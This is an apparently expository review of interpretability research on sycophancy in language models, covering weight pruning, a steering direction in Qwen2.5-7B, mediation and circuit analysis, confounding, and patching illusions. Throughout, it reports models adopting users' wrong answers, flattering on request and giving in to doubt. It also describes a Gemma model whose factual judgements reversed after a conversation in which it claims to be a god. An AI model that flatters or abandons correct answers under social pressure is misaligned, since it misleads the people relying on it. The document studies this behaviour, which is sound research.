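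Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic if judged only by its responses to users, but it also rejected most claims from reliable sources, including useful corrections. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that correct hints improved accuracy more when they came from people with more expertise, but that incorrect hints from experts made models more confident in wrong answers.

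Shapira and colleagues point out that differences between models could have a simpler cause, since a model that is very confident in its first answer will keep it whoever disagrees. They therefore also changed the behaviour of individual models, using system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and, in open models, steering. Interventions that reduced agreement with users also reduced agreement with reliable sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

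The system prompts mentioned only the user, so their effect on other sources is informative. But one prompt included an instruction to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, and a model could reasonably apply that to a user's report of what a professor said.

### Removing a thousand weights

To test whether the two behaviours share parts of the network, Shapira and colleagues looked for weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Weights are the fixed numbers that a network learns in training and uses to compute its activations. The researchers collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and estimated how setting each weight w to zero would change the loss ℓ, which is larger when the model finds an answer less likely:

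change in ℓ ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w.

A large positive value means removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 others to zero, out of the billions in the model.

On new questions with similar wording, the share of answers changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models largely kept their other abilities, including the ability to learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt.

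The models also became less responsive to sources described as reliable, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. The next table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supports a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
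| Reliable source supports a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User supports the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source supports the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning cut the influence of a user's wrong answer by 35%, but the influence of a reliable source's correct answer by 53%. Pruning worked better in Qwen, where it cut the harmful influence by 42% and the useful influence by 25%.

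The researchers then chose a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. It shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. A set chosen for recalling facts shared only about 1%. Choosing the sycophancy set again with different examples gave an 85% overlap in Llama and 70% in Qwen. The two behaviours therefore share many more weights than chance or general question-answering would explain, but each also seems to depend on weights that the other does not.

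Like further training, pruning changes how the network responds to a mediator, so it does not measure an indirect effect. The shared weights might carry out a step that follows any judgement about the speaker, such as retrieving the option that the prompt proposed, and the opinion heads described earlier might do something similar. A network could then estimate the reliability of users and professors in separate places and still need the same weights to act on either estimate.

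### The case for a user model

Most of these results are compatible with a user-model explanation. In the calculation with Bayes' rule, r is the reliability of whoever makes the claim. When that person is the user, an estimate of r is part of the user model, which covers more than intent. Users influence models more than acquaintances do, and physicians more than laypeople do, which suggests that models may estimate reliability.

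This defence assumes that the model overestimates what the user knows, whereas the reassurance explanation requires it to infer what the user wants. Correcting the model's estimate of the user's intent would not fix an overestimate of their knowledge. The model might also give the same default weight to any claim in its prompt, in which case it would not need to estimate anything about this particular user.

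Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment also produced some evidence that models respond to what users want. It included prompts such as "I really want the answer to be {b}", where {b} stands for an option. A wish isn't evidence about which answer is correct, so it should have little effect on a model that responds only to evidence. Before pruning, Llama changed 57.7% of its answers in this condition, about as many as when users stated or questioned an answer in the ordinary way. Qwen changed 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for the ordinary phrasings.

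A system prompt telling the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct affected the two kinds of pressure differently. In Llama, it lowered the rate to 4.3% for wishes but only to 21.8% for ordinary statements of belief. In Qwen, the rate fell to 41.8% for wishes and 48.3% for statements of belief. Wishes and beliefs may therefore affect answers partly through different mechanisms, although pruning weakened both effects.

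The wish prompts do not establish that inferred intent mediates sycophancy. They name an option, which can make a model more likely to choose it, and "I'd be pleased if you said {b}" comes close to an instruction. Comparing them with "My brother really wants the answer to be {b}" would show whether it matters that the wish is the user's own. The frontier models were not tested with the wish prompts, so it is unclear whether they respond in the same way.

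Inferred intent is a more plausible mediator of social sycophancy than of factual sycophancy. Pruning had no consistent effect on social sycophancy, and on open-ended requests the average rate of sycophantic replies was still 93% in Llama and 95% in Qwen. This agrees with the earlier finding that different kinds of sycophancy have different directions in activation space. What the user wants also partly determines which reply is appropriate when they ask for comfort, but not when they ask a factual question. Inferred intent could therefore mediate excessive reassurance, as Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments suggest, even if it contributes little when a model adopts a wrong answer to an exam question.

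## A sycophancy direction in Qwen: steering against natural behaviour

Cheng and colleagues' validation-seeking experiments showed that steering can change how much a model flatters, but they did not show how much of its ordinary flattery depends on the steered direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, measured both for a sycophancy direction in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering along this direction halved the model's sycophancy score. But when they replaced the model's values along the direction with those from ordinary, less sycophantic runs, they removed less than a third of the effect they were trying to explain.

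### Extracting the direction

The researchers put each of 256 questions to the model under two instructions, one calling for sycophantic answers and the other for answers without sycophancy. They averaged the layer-20 activations over the tokens of each answer. Then they subtracted the mean for the non-sycophantic answers (μ₋) from the mean for the sycophantic ones (μ₊) and scaled the result to length 1:

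v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

The coordinate of an activation h along this direction is z = vᵀh, a single number, whereas h has 3,584 components. The researchers picked layer 20 by testing where steering worked on a separate set of questions, so they selected the direction for its control over behaviour.

GPT-4.1-mini scored replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. On 64 new questions, replies under the sycophantic instruction scored 80.2 on average. Steering against the direction at every token of the prompt and the reply lowered this to 38.7. Replies under the other instruction scored about 23, so steering lowered the score by roughly 70% as much as changing the instruction would have.

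### Circuits before and after the direction

The coordinate is at layer 20, so components in earlier layers produce its value and components in later layers turn it into words. A circuit is a set of connections, or edges, between components. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu looked for a reconstruction circuit, whose edges reproduce a given change in the coordinate, and a transmission circuit, whose edges carry the effect of steering from layer 20 to the next-token predictions.

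Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated each edge's importance from gradients. They then scored a circuit by mixing two runs, which they called clean and corrupted:

F = [m(circuit only) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

N = [m(clean) − m(circuit removed)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Here m is the outcome. In a "circuit only" run, the circuit's edges take their values from the clean run and all other edges take theirs from the corrupted run. A "circuit removed" run does the opposite. In mediation analysis, F is the circuit's pure indirect effect (PIE) and N its natural indirect effect (NIE), each as a share of the total effect. The researchers called a circuit faithful if F was at least 85%.

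For the transmission circuit, the clean run is steered and the corrupted run is unsteered. Steered and unsteered replies soon diverge, so the researchers compared the two runs on the same text, one token at a time, and kept the positions where the runs predicted different next tokens. A circuit of 2,998 edges, about 4% of those available, had an F of 91.63% and an N of 99.68%. It also accounted for nearly all of steering's effect on complete replies.

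| Condition | Mean sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 80.2 |
| Steering | 38.7 |
| Steering through the circuit only | 39.4 |
| Steering through a random circuit only | 79.7 |
| Steering with the circuit removed | 80.0 |
| Steering with a random circuit removed | 37.0 |

This is thorough evidence about how steering works. But both scores are measured against the total effect of steering, so a circuit could score 100% even if the coordinate never changed in ordinary use.

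A compact transmission circuit does not identify the direction that produced it either. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026; a different group from the one that studied validation-seeking) compared refusal directions found by three methods. The directions were modestly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and each direction worked well through the others' circuits. All three directions concerned refusal and shared a layer, so the overlap may come from the behaviour, the layer or both.

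The reconstruction circuit for sycophancy was much harder to find. When the researchers changed only the coordinate, the largest circuit they tested that connected the input to the coordinate had 14,656 edges and an F of only 77.1%. When they changed the instruction instead, a circuit of 200,000 edges reproduced 82.89% of the resulting change in the coordinate.

They also looked for circuits running from the instruction to the answer. Removing one circuit of 9,776 edges eliminated the instruction's effect on the model's preference between answers (N = 101.1%), but keeping only that circuit preserved little of the effect (F = 16.9%). The difference of 84 percentage points is due to interaction, because most of these edges' effect depends on the rest of the network also having processed the sycophantic instruction.

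### Replacing the coordinate

The test that bears most directly on mediation used 64 questions, each paired with both instructions. The cue is the sycophantic instruction, and the other instruction supplies the comparison value. The researchers ran the model with the sycophantic instruction and replaced its layer-20 coordinate with the value from the paired run:

h′ = h₊ + vvᵀ(h₋ − h₊).

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations at the same token of the answer under the two instructions. The formula sets the coordinate to its value in h₋ and leaves the rest of h₊ unchanged. The network's own activations determine the size of the change for each question and token, so the result is Y(1, M(0)), which the validation-seeking experiments lacked.

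The researchers measured the outcome as the model's preference between two stored answers to each question, one sycophantic and one normal. They fed each answer to the model, averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens, and subtracted the normal answer's average from the sycophantic one's. Using stored answers keeps the tokens aligned between runs.

The mean preference was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the other. The total effect of the instruction is therefore

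0.2508 − (−0.1460) = 0.3968.

Replacing the coordinate removed 29.73% of this, or 0.1180. That lowered the preference for sycophantic answers from 0.2508 to 0.1328, so the model still favoured them. The researchers also replaced everything in the layer-20 state except the coordinate, and then replaced the whole state.

| Replaced at layer 20 | Preference removed | Preference left | Share of the total effect removed |
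|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinate | 0.1180 | 0.1328 | 29.73% |
| The rest of the state | 0.1925 | 0.0583 | 48.51% |
| The whole state | 0.3206 | −0.0698 | 80.80% |

An NIE of 29.73% is large for one dimension out of 3,584. It is 37% of the effect of replacing the whole state. But the direction does not carry most of the instruction's effect, as someone who had seen only the steering results might have guessed it did.

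The 70% from steering and the 29.73% from replacement measure different outcomes. In an ordinary reply, a slightly warmer first sentence can also lead to a warmer second one, but a stored answer stays the same whatever the intervention does, so an effect cannot grow this way. Replacing the coordinate while the model wrote its own replies might therefore have had a larger or smaller effect on their judged sycophancy.

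### Why the percentages need not add up

The first two percentages in the table come from separate runs. Each run starts with everything at its sycophantic value, then replaces either the coordinate or the rest of the state, leaving the other unchanged. The percentages are therefore not two parts of one total, even though their sum, 78.24%, is close to the 80.80% for the whole state.

If either part alone could sustain the flattery, as a backup attention head can replace a disabled one, both percentages would be zero. They would both be 100% if the flattery needed both parts.

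In Qwen, replacing the whole state removes 80.80 − 78.24 = 2.56 percentage points more than the sum of the effects of replacing the coordinate and the rest of the state separately. This difference is the interaction between the two parts. Once the rest has its non-sycophantic value, replacing the coordinate as well removes another 80.80 − 48.51 = 32.29 percentage points, slightly more than the 29.73 it removes on its own. The experiment therefore showed that the two parts contributed almost independently on this measure, which could not have been assumed beforehand.

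Replacing the whole state still left 19.20% of the effect, or 0.0762. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that overwriting a layer is guaranteed to remove a cue's whole effect only if every token is overwritten. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu replaced the state only at the answer tokens, so attention heads after layer 20 could still read the original activations of the prompt tokens, including those of the sycophantic instruction.

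*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions not to use a particular word. It replaced the activation at a single token with the activation from a run without the instruction. In any layer up to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still get the instruction from other tokens. At layer 27, the same patch raised the probability by 0.38 in cases where the model had followed the instruction.

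The replacement may also have missed the start of the answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model predicts the first token of the reply at the last token of the prompt. An edit that begins at the reply's first token therefore comes too late to affect that prediction.

### Refusal looks simpler, on a different test

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran a similar study of refusal in the same model, using a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones at layer 15. A connected circuit of 699 edges, 0.27% of those available, reconstructed the coordinate along this direction almost completely. They then disabled a larger set of 3,000 edges and tested whether the coordinate could restore refusals.

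On 64 harmful prompts, the log-odds of refusal averaged 4.943 in the intact model and −9.734 with those edges disabled. Restoring the coordinate to its original value at every prompt token raised the log-odds to 4.099. The share recovered is

(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%,

with a 95% confidence interval of 90.7% to 97.6%. Restoring the whole state brought the log-odds back to exactly 4.943. That is what we would expect, because this time the researchers restored the state at every token that could influence the outcome.

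The 94.2% for refusal and the 29.73% for sycophancy can't be compared directly as measures of how well one direction explains each behaviour. The researchers chose the 3,000 edges for their contribution to the refusal coordinate, and disabled them by giving them the values they take in a run with the refusal direction removed from every layer. By design, this concentrated the damage on the coordinate, so restoring the coordinate repaired most of it. Changing the instruction from sycophantic to non-sycophantic may alter far more of the network's state.

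The tests also run in opposite directions. The refusal test restored one original value in a damaged run, which resembles a PIE, while the sycophancy test removed one value from an intact run, which gives an NIE. A refusal test that matched the sycophancy test more closely would use a harmful prompt and set the coordinate to its value on a similar harmless prompt.

One of the refusal experiments comes closer to that. Removing the direction at layer 15 from otherwise intact harmful prompts lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.943 to −4.064, making refusal unlikely. The coordinate clearly matters for harmful prompts, but removing the direction sets it to zero, which may be well outside the range for harmless prompts.

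### The dose matters

As in the validation-seeking experiments, steering may push a mediator further than any cue does. Let f(z) be the rate of flattering replies when the cue is in the prompt and the coordinate is z. If the coordinate is z₁ with the cue and z₀ without it, then for a single prompt

NIE = f(z₁) − f(z₀)

steering effect = f(z₁) − f(z₁ − a),

where a is how far steering lowers the coordinate. The two are sure to match only when a = z₁ − z₀.

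Dividing a large steering effect by the size of the push does not solve the problem unless f is a straight line. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, showed that in a simplified language model, the probability of a steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. They found mostly the same shape in real models. Suppose two invented chatbots both follow the S-shaped curve

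f(z) = 100% / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In both, the cue raises the coordinate by 2 and the experimenter steers it down by 8.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate with the cue → flattering replies | 5 → 99.3% | 1 → 73.1% |
| Coordinate without the cue → flattering replies | 3 → 95.3% | −1 → 26.9% |
| Coordinate after steering → flattering replies | −3 → 4.7% | −7 → 0.1% |
| NIE | 4 points | 46 points |
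| Steering effect | 95 points | 73 points |

Steering has a larger effect on chatbot A, but the coordinate mediates over ten times as much of the cue's effect in chatbot B. The push was four times the natural change, but dividing the steering effects by four would not recover the mediated effects. It would give 24 points for A, about six times too many, and 18 for B, less than half the true figure.

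Steering vectors can be far larger than this. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the median change that a suitable prompt caused in the same activation, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. At full strength, steering achieved 54% of the effect of patching in the correct activations at that layer and every later one in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. When scaled down to the length of the median prompt-induced change, the vectors achieved only 0.7% and 1.7%.

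Those figures don't show that the model does not use its natural activations. Shih and colleagues edited a single token at one layer, and patching in the correct activation there also did almost nothing, so the information may have travelled by other routes. They had also selected tasks and layers where steering worked especially well. But an experimenter could not have learned any of this from the full-strength results alone.

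The effect of steering depends on which tokens are steered, so a larger dose does not always produce a larger effect. In another comparison, on 300 questions, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu moved the layer-20 sycophancy coordinate by twice the difference between the two instructions, starting only after the model had predicted the first token of its reply. This closed 21.0% of the gap in judged sycophancy between the instructions, far less than when they steered the prompt as well. Steering the prompt along a separate direction at layer 15 closed 54.5%, and combining the two interventions closed 74.9%. An intervention on the reply alone can miss an effect that the cue has already had on the prompt's activations.

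Even a dose of natural size can use an unnatural route. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network classifies the input as A. Steering by exactly the average difference produces the expected answer, but only by activating a unit that no natural input activates.

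Replacing a coordinate with its value from a paired run avoids an arbitrary dose but does not entirely avoid this second problem, because it can combine a coordinate and a surrounding state that never occur together in ordinary runs. The 29.73% is a much better estimate of mediation than any steering result, though such combinations may have affected it.

### Flattery on instruction

The experiment covers one model. "Natural" here means only that the researchers let the instruction change the activations instead of choosing the change themselves. A model instructed to be sycophantic can comply without estimating whether its user wants reassurance, information or anything else. The comparison run instructed the model to avoid sycophancy, so the total effect is the difference between encouraging and discouraging it. A plea for comfort added to an otherwise neutral prompt might have a smaller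 effect and pass through different parts of the network.

Some kinds of sycophancy that users provoke may have no direction like those that work for instructed sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* examined what happens when a user questions a correct answer, such as by asking "Are you sure?" Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer about 42% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B about 43%. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction at the last token of the prompt that predicted when the model would give in. On new questions, the best directions had an AUC of 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, both close to chance. The same method perfectly distinguished prompts with and without an objection. These models are much smaller than the one that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied, and giving in to doubt is a form of factual sycophancy, so both results can be right.

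The direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also represents the model's behaviour, or something correlated with it such as a warm tone, rather than the user. If a model flatters because it infers that the user wants reassurance, a sycophancy direction could encode the resulting decision to flatter. It could encode the same decision if the model were following an instruction or reacting to the prompt's wording. So even if replacing this coordinate had removed the entire effect, that would not have supported the reassurance explanation over the others, and the 29.73% does not count against that explanation.

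## Confounding by shared representations

A direction labelled "seeks validation" could be as ambiguous as the sycophancy direction in Qwen, because people who want reassurance often write about painful subjects in emotional language. This confounding differs from that in the immigration experiment, where a fearful disposition could have affected both anxiety and opinion.

Overwriting the mediator's activation removes confounding by whatever produced its original value, because the new value no longer depends on those causes. However, the patch changes everything that the activation represents, which may include more than the inferred intent. If the "seeks validation" direction also carries distress, the patch changes both, and the measured effect combines the two. Any part of the effect that comes through distress is an off-target effect, meaning a change in the outcome that an intervention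 causes through something other than the intended mediator.

### How a step along one direction moves another

Suppose a network has a direction i for the user's intent and a direction w for warmth, each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Adding α units of the intent direction to an activation h changes its coordinates along both:

iᵀ(h + αi) = iᵀh + α

wᵀ(h + αi) = wᵀh + α · cos θ.

If the outcome rises by b for each unit of intent and by c for each unit of warmth, the step changes it by

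α(b + c · cos θ).

Suppose the intent and warmth directions have a cosine of 0.4, and the outcome rises by b = 0.1 per unit of intent and c = 0.5 per unit of warmth. A step of one unit along the intent direction then raises the outcome by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. Two thirds of that increase comes through warmth, so an experimenter who attributed it all to intent would overstate the effect of intent by a factor of three. Patching has the same problem, because changing the intent coordinate by one unit also changes the warmth coordinate by 0.4. Off-target effects can also hide a real effect. If the cosine were −0.2, the two contributions would cancel and the step would not change the outcome.

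A cosine of 0.4 is large for two unrelated directions. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, like the one in the Qwen experiment, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. But the overlap could come from the experimenter's prompts mixing intent and warmth, even if the network stores the two at right angles. For example, if the prompts that seek validation differ from the comparison prompts by one unit of intent and 0.44 units of warmth, the difference between the two averages has a cosine of 0.4 with the warmth direction.

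### Testing whether a direction exists

An experimenter should check that a direction carries any information at all before testing what else it carries. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (September 2026), which found no reliable direction for giving in to objections, describes a series of checks for this. Aamir and Bin Adil asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then objected to each answer in four ways. The scripted user expressed doubt, claimed to be an expert, said the answer was upsetting, or reported that everyone else disagreed.

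Another language model classified each reply by whether it kept the correct answer, switched to a wrong one or abandoned the answer without choosing another. Searching the replies for the correct answer would have put the rate at which the models gave in 18 percentage points too low for Qwen and 24 too low for Llama, because a reply such as "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". Qwen switched to a wrong answer more often after simple doubt (49.7%) than after the emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama switched more often after the emotional appeal (52.4%) than after simple doubt (37.8%).

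The researchers then compared activations at the last token of the prompt in cases where the model went on to switch its answer and cases where it kept it. The model switches more readily on some questions than on others, so a simple comparison could have found a direction that represented the topic. To avoid this, they took the difference within each question that had produced both outcomes and averaged these differences.

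They tested each direction on questions they hadn't used to find it. To see how well a meaningless direction could score, they also repeated the whole procedure 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to distinguish prompts with an objection from prompts without one. They decided in advance to continue only if the AUC was at least 0.70 and at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

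| AUC | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the same questions used to find the direction | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Tested on new questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Positive control | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Llama would have passed the 0.70 threshold without the test on new questions. In a pilot with 52 examples from Qwen, the gap was larger, with an AUC of 0.81 on the old questions and 0.53 on new ones. Each of Qwen's activations has 1,536 numbers, and with only 52 examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups. Because the direction failed the test, the researchers did not run the planned experiment of removing it, so the study has no estimate of the direction's effect on answers.

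Even Qwen's 0.582, slightly above the threshold, may reflect the wording of the objections. The models always chose the most probable token, so the same question and objection always produced the same reply. Within a question, then, the prompts that led to a switch differed from the others only in the objection. The study's counts imply that knowing only which of the four objections the user made is enough to predict switches with an AUC of about 0.56 in Qwen and 0.57 in Llama. A direction that distinguished an upset user from a doubtful one could predict switches as well as the study's directions without representing any decision to give in.

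The positive control shows that the procedure works on an easy problem, but not that it would find a subtle direction. An objection adds a whole sentence to the prompt, and the control worked best in the first two layers, where the researchers suspect that length and format account for much of the difference. Despite the null result, the network's activations on the prompt had to contain whatever decided the outcome, because the prompt fully determined each reply. That information may have been spread over several tokens or held in a form that no single direction captures.

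These checks protect against directions that are only noise, but not against a direction that represents something real and has the wrong label. If larger models often gave in to upset users, a direction for the user's distress could pass every check, and steering along it might well change the answers.

### Patches that open an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way patching can give misleading results. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results to get the output, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, the second could have an effect but is always zero, and the third appears to determine the output on its own.

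Suppose an experimenter patches the direction midway between the first two numbers, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. This changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch exactly reproduces the effect of the input, although it does not change the third number. Because the first number differs between the runs, patching this direction makes the second number nonzero, which changes the output.

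The researchers found a similar case in the smallest GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. The best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but replacing the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened that preference. At least three quarters of that activation's dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. When the researchers patched only the part of the direction that affects the output, the figure fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test lowered the figure only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% means that the preference reversed.

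Makelov et al. (2023) call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that by this test, even the third number in the example, whose direction is (0, 0, 1), would count as an illusion. One part of that direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and patching with the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than to 5.

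That result depends on leaving the second part at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using directions of length 1, and at that length both the second part and the corresponding part of the misleading direction give the full 5. At the shorter lengths, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, while the third number keeps only 20%. So in this small network, the test fails to identify the misleading direction with either choice of length.

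Wu and colleagues also point out that the 46.7% shift in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. This matters less for mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a component, not whether that component alone can reverse the answer. A stronger objection is that, in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found each direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The capitulation study shows that a direction can seem to work on the examples used to find it and fail on new ones.

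The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. Mediation analysis cannot distinguish the two directions either, since patching either one alone transfers the whole effect (an NIE of 100%). In GPT-2, however, we can compare the direction with the layer that contains it. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has almost none, the rest of the layer must be cancelling that effect in ordinary runs.

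The sycophancy coordinate in Qwen passes this comparison because its effect and the effect of the rest of the layer's state were nearly additive instead of cancelling. That makes this kind of misleading result less likely, but it does not show what the coordinate represents.

Also, no input to the small network could produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1). Patching can also create unnatural activations in Grant and colleagues' small classifier, where steering activated a unit that natural inputs never activate. Copying only the coordinate from the first class A input into the first class B input would leave that unit at zero, but it would make another value negative that is 0 or 1 for every natural input. Other units might respond to that negative value.

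### The same direction later in a conversation

The algebra above treats b, c and the cosine as fixed, but a direction's effect can depend on the preceding conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied directions for factuality in Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained probes to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, then gave the models prewritten conversations, including one in which the model claims spiritual powers and eventually describes itself as a god.

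After that conversation, the probe's readings reversed for questions about chakras, the conversation's topic, so that false answers looked true and true ones false. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The 27-billion-parameter model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero. A conversation about the model's consciousness also reversed the readings on its topic, while stories that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

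The researchers then steered the model along a separate direction, taken from the token just before the answer and meant to push the model towards "yes". It did so when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made the model favour "no". After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as it had with no earlier conversation.

This experiment did not measure sycophancy or the user model, and the reversal appeared in only one of the two conversations. Lampinen and colleagues note that because the two directions come from different tokens, the steering result does not show that the reversed probe readings affected the answers. The result does show that an intervention tested on short prompts can have the opposite effect in a long conversation. If a direction for validation-seeking behaved the same way, resetting it to its uncued value could increase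 flattery, and an average over short and long conversations might show no effect.

### Separate behaviours and shared parts

The likely overlap between a direction for user intent and directions for other concepts depends on how the network represents sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for agreement and praise. They also compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement, where the user is right. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, then became somewhat more similar again. Steering along one direction in an early layer would therefore move the model's activations almost as far along the other.

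On average across layers, steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the other behaviours by about one point at most. This is weaker evidence of separation than it appears, because the test could not detect the most likely overlap. The model already answered the questions correctly and half of the users' claims were true, so before steering, genuine agreement was at its maximum of about 50% and sycophantic agreement was close to zero. Genuine agreement therefore could not have risen even if steering had strengthened agreement in general, and sycophantic agreement could not have fallen when the researchers steered against genuine agreement.

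The experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, avoids most of this problem because the model already agreed with many false claims. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours, and steering along the genuine direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem partly separate, though steering had larger side effects than it did on the simpler questions.

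Models may also represent different reasons for agreeing separately. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onwards, probes distinguished these modes perfectly, although the replies were often hard to tell apart. The instructions differed, so the probes might have detected their wording. When the researchers replaced the instructions with situations designed to produce each mode, the probes were still right 96.7% of the time, but the descriptions of those situations could also differ in wording.

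Adding eight directions for a mode to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from a run that included the instructions had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. This resembles a large pure indirect effect (PIE) with a small natural indirect effect (NIE), although the removal set the directions to zero rather than to their values in the neutral run. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy. However, they removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could still have retrieved the information from earlier tokens. The abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry", but according to the detailed findings, the modes mostly share attention heads and only warmth has specialised ones.

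The amount of overlap can also vary between models. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on one kind therefore worked well on the other in Gemma (AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91) but less well in Llama (0.70 and 0.61).

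The factual and opinion directions had a small cosine, but steering along the factual direction still affected opinion sycophancy. In Llama, varying the steering strength changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 percentage points, about a third of the 59-point change from steering along the opinion direction. Baez and colleagues took their activations from the end of the model's reply, so the directions may partly reflect text that the model had already written. The steering results show that the directions can affect later replies, but not that they represent the reason the model gives in to the user.

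Other studies find more sharing, though often in network components larger than a single direction. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* ranked attention heads twice, once by how differently they responded to correct and incorrect opinions and once by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, disabling the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging whether statements were true stayed at about 70%.

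The same study shows that two behaviours can share heads without sharing a direction. Many of these heads also mattered for agreement on contested opinions, but their outputs for opinions had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14 with their outputs for factual correctness. The cosine similarities between sycophancy and lying were much higher, from 0.43 to 0.81. Patching a whole head could therefore change several behaviours that patching one direction in its output would not. As noted earlier, comparing correct with incorrect opinions tends to find heads that respond to whether a claim is true, so this overlap is little evidence of what the network represents about its user.

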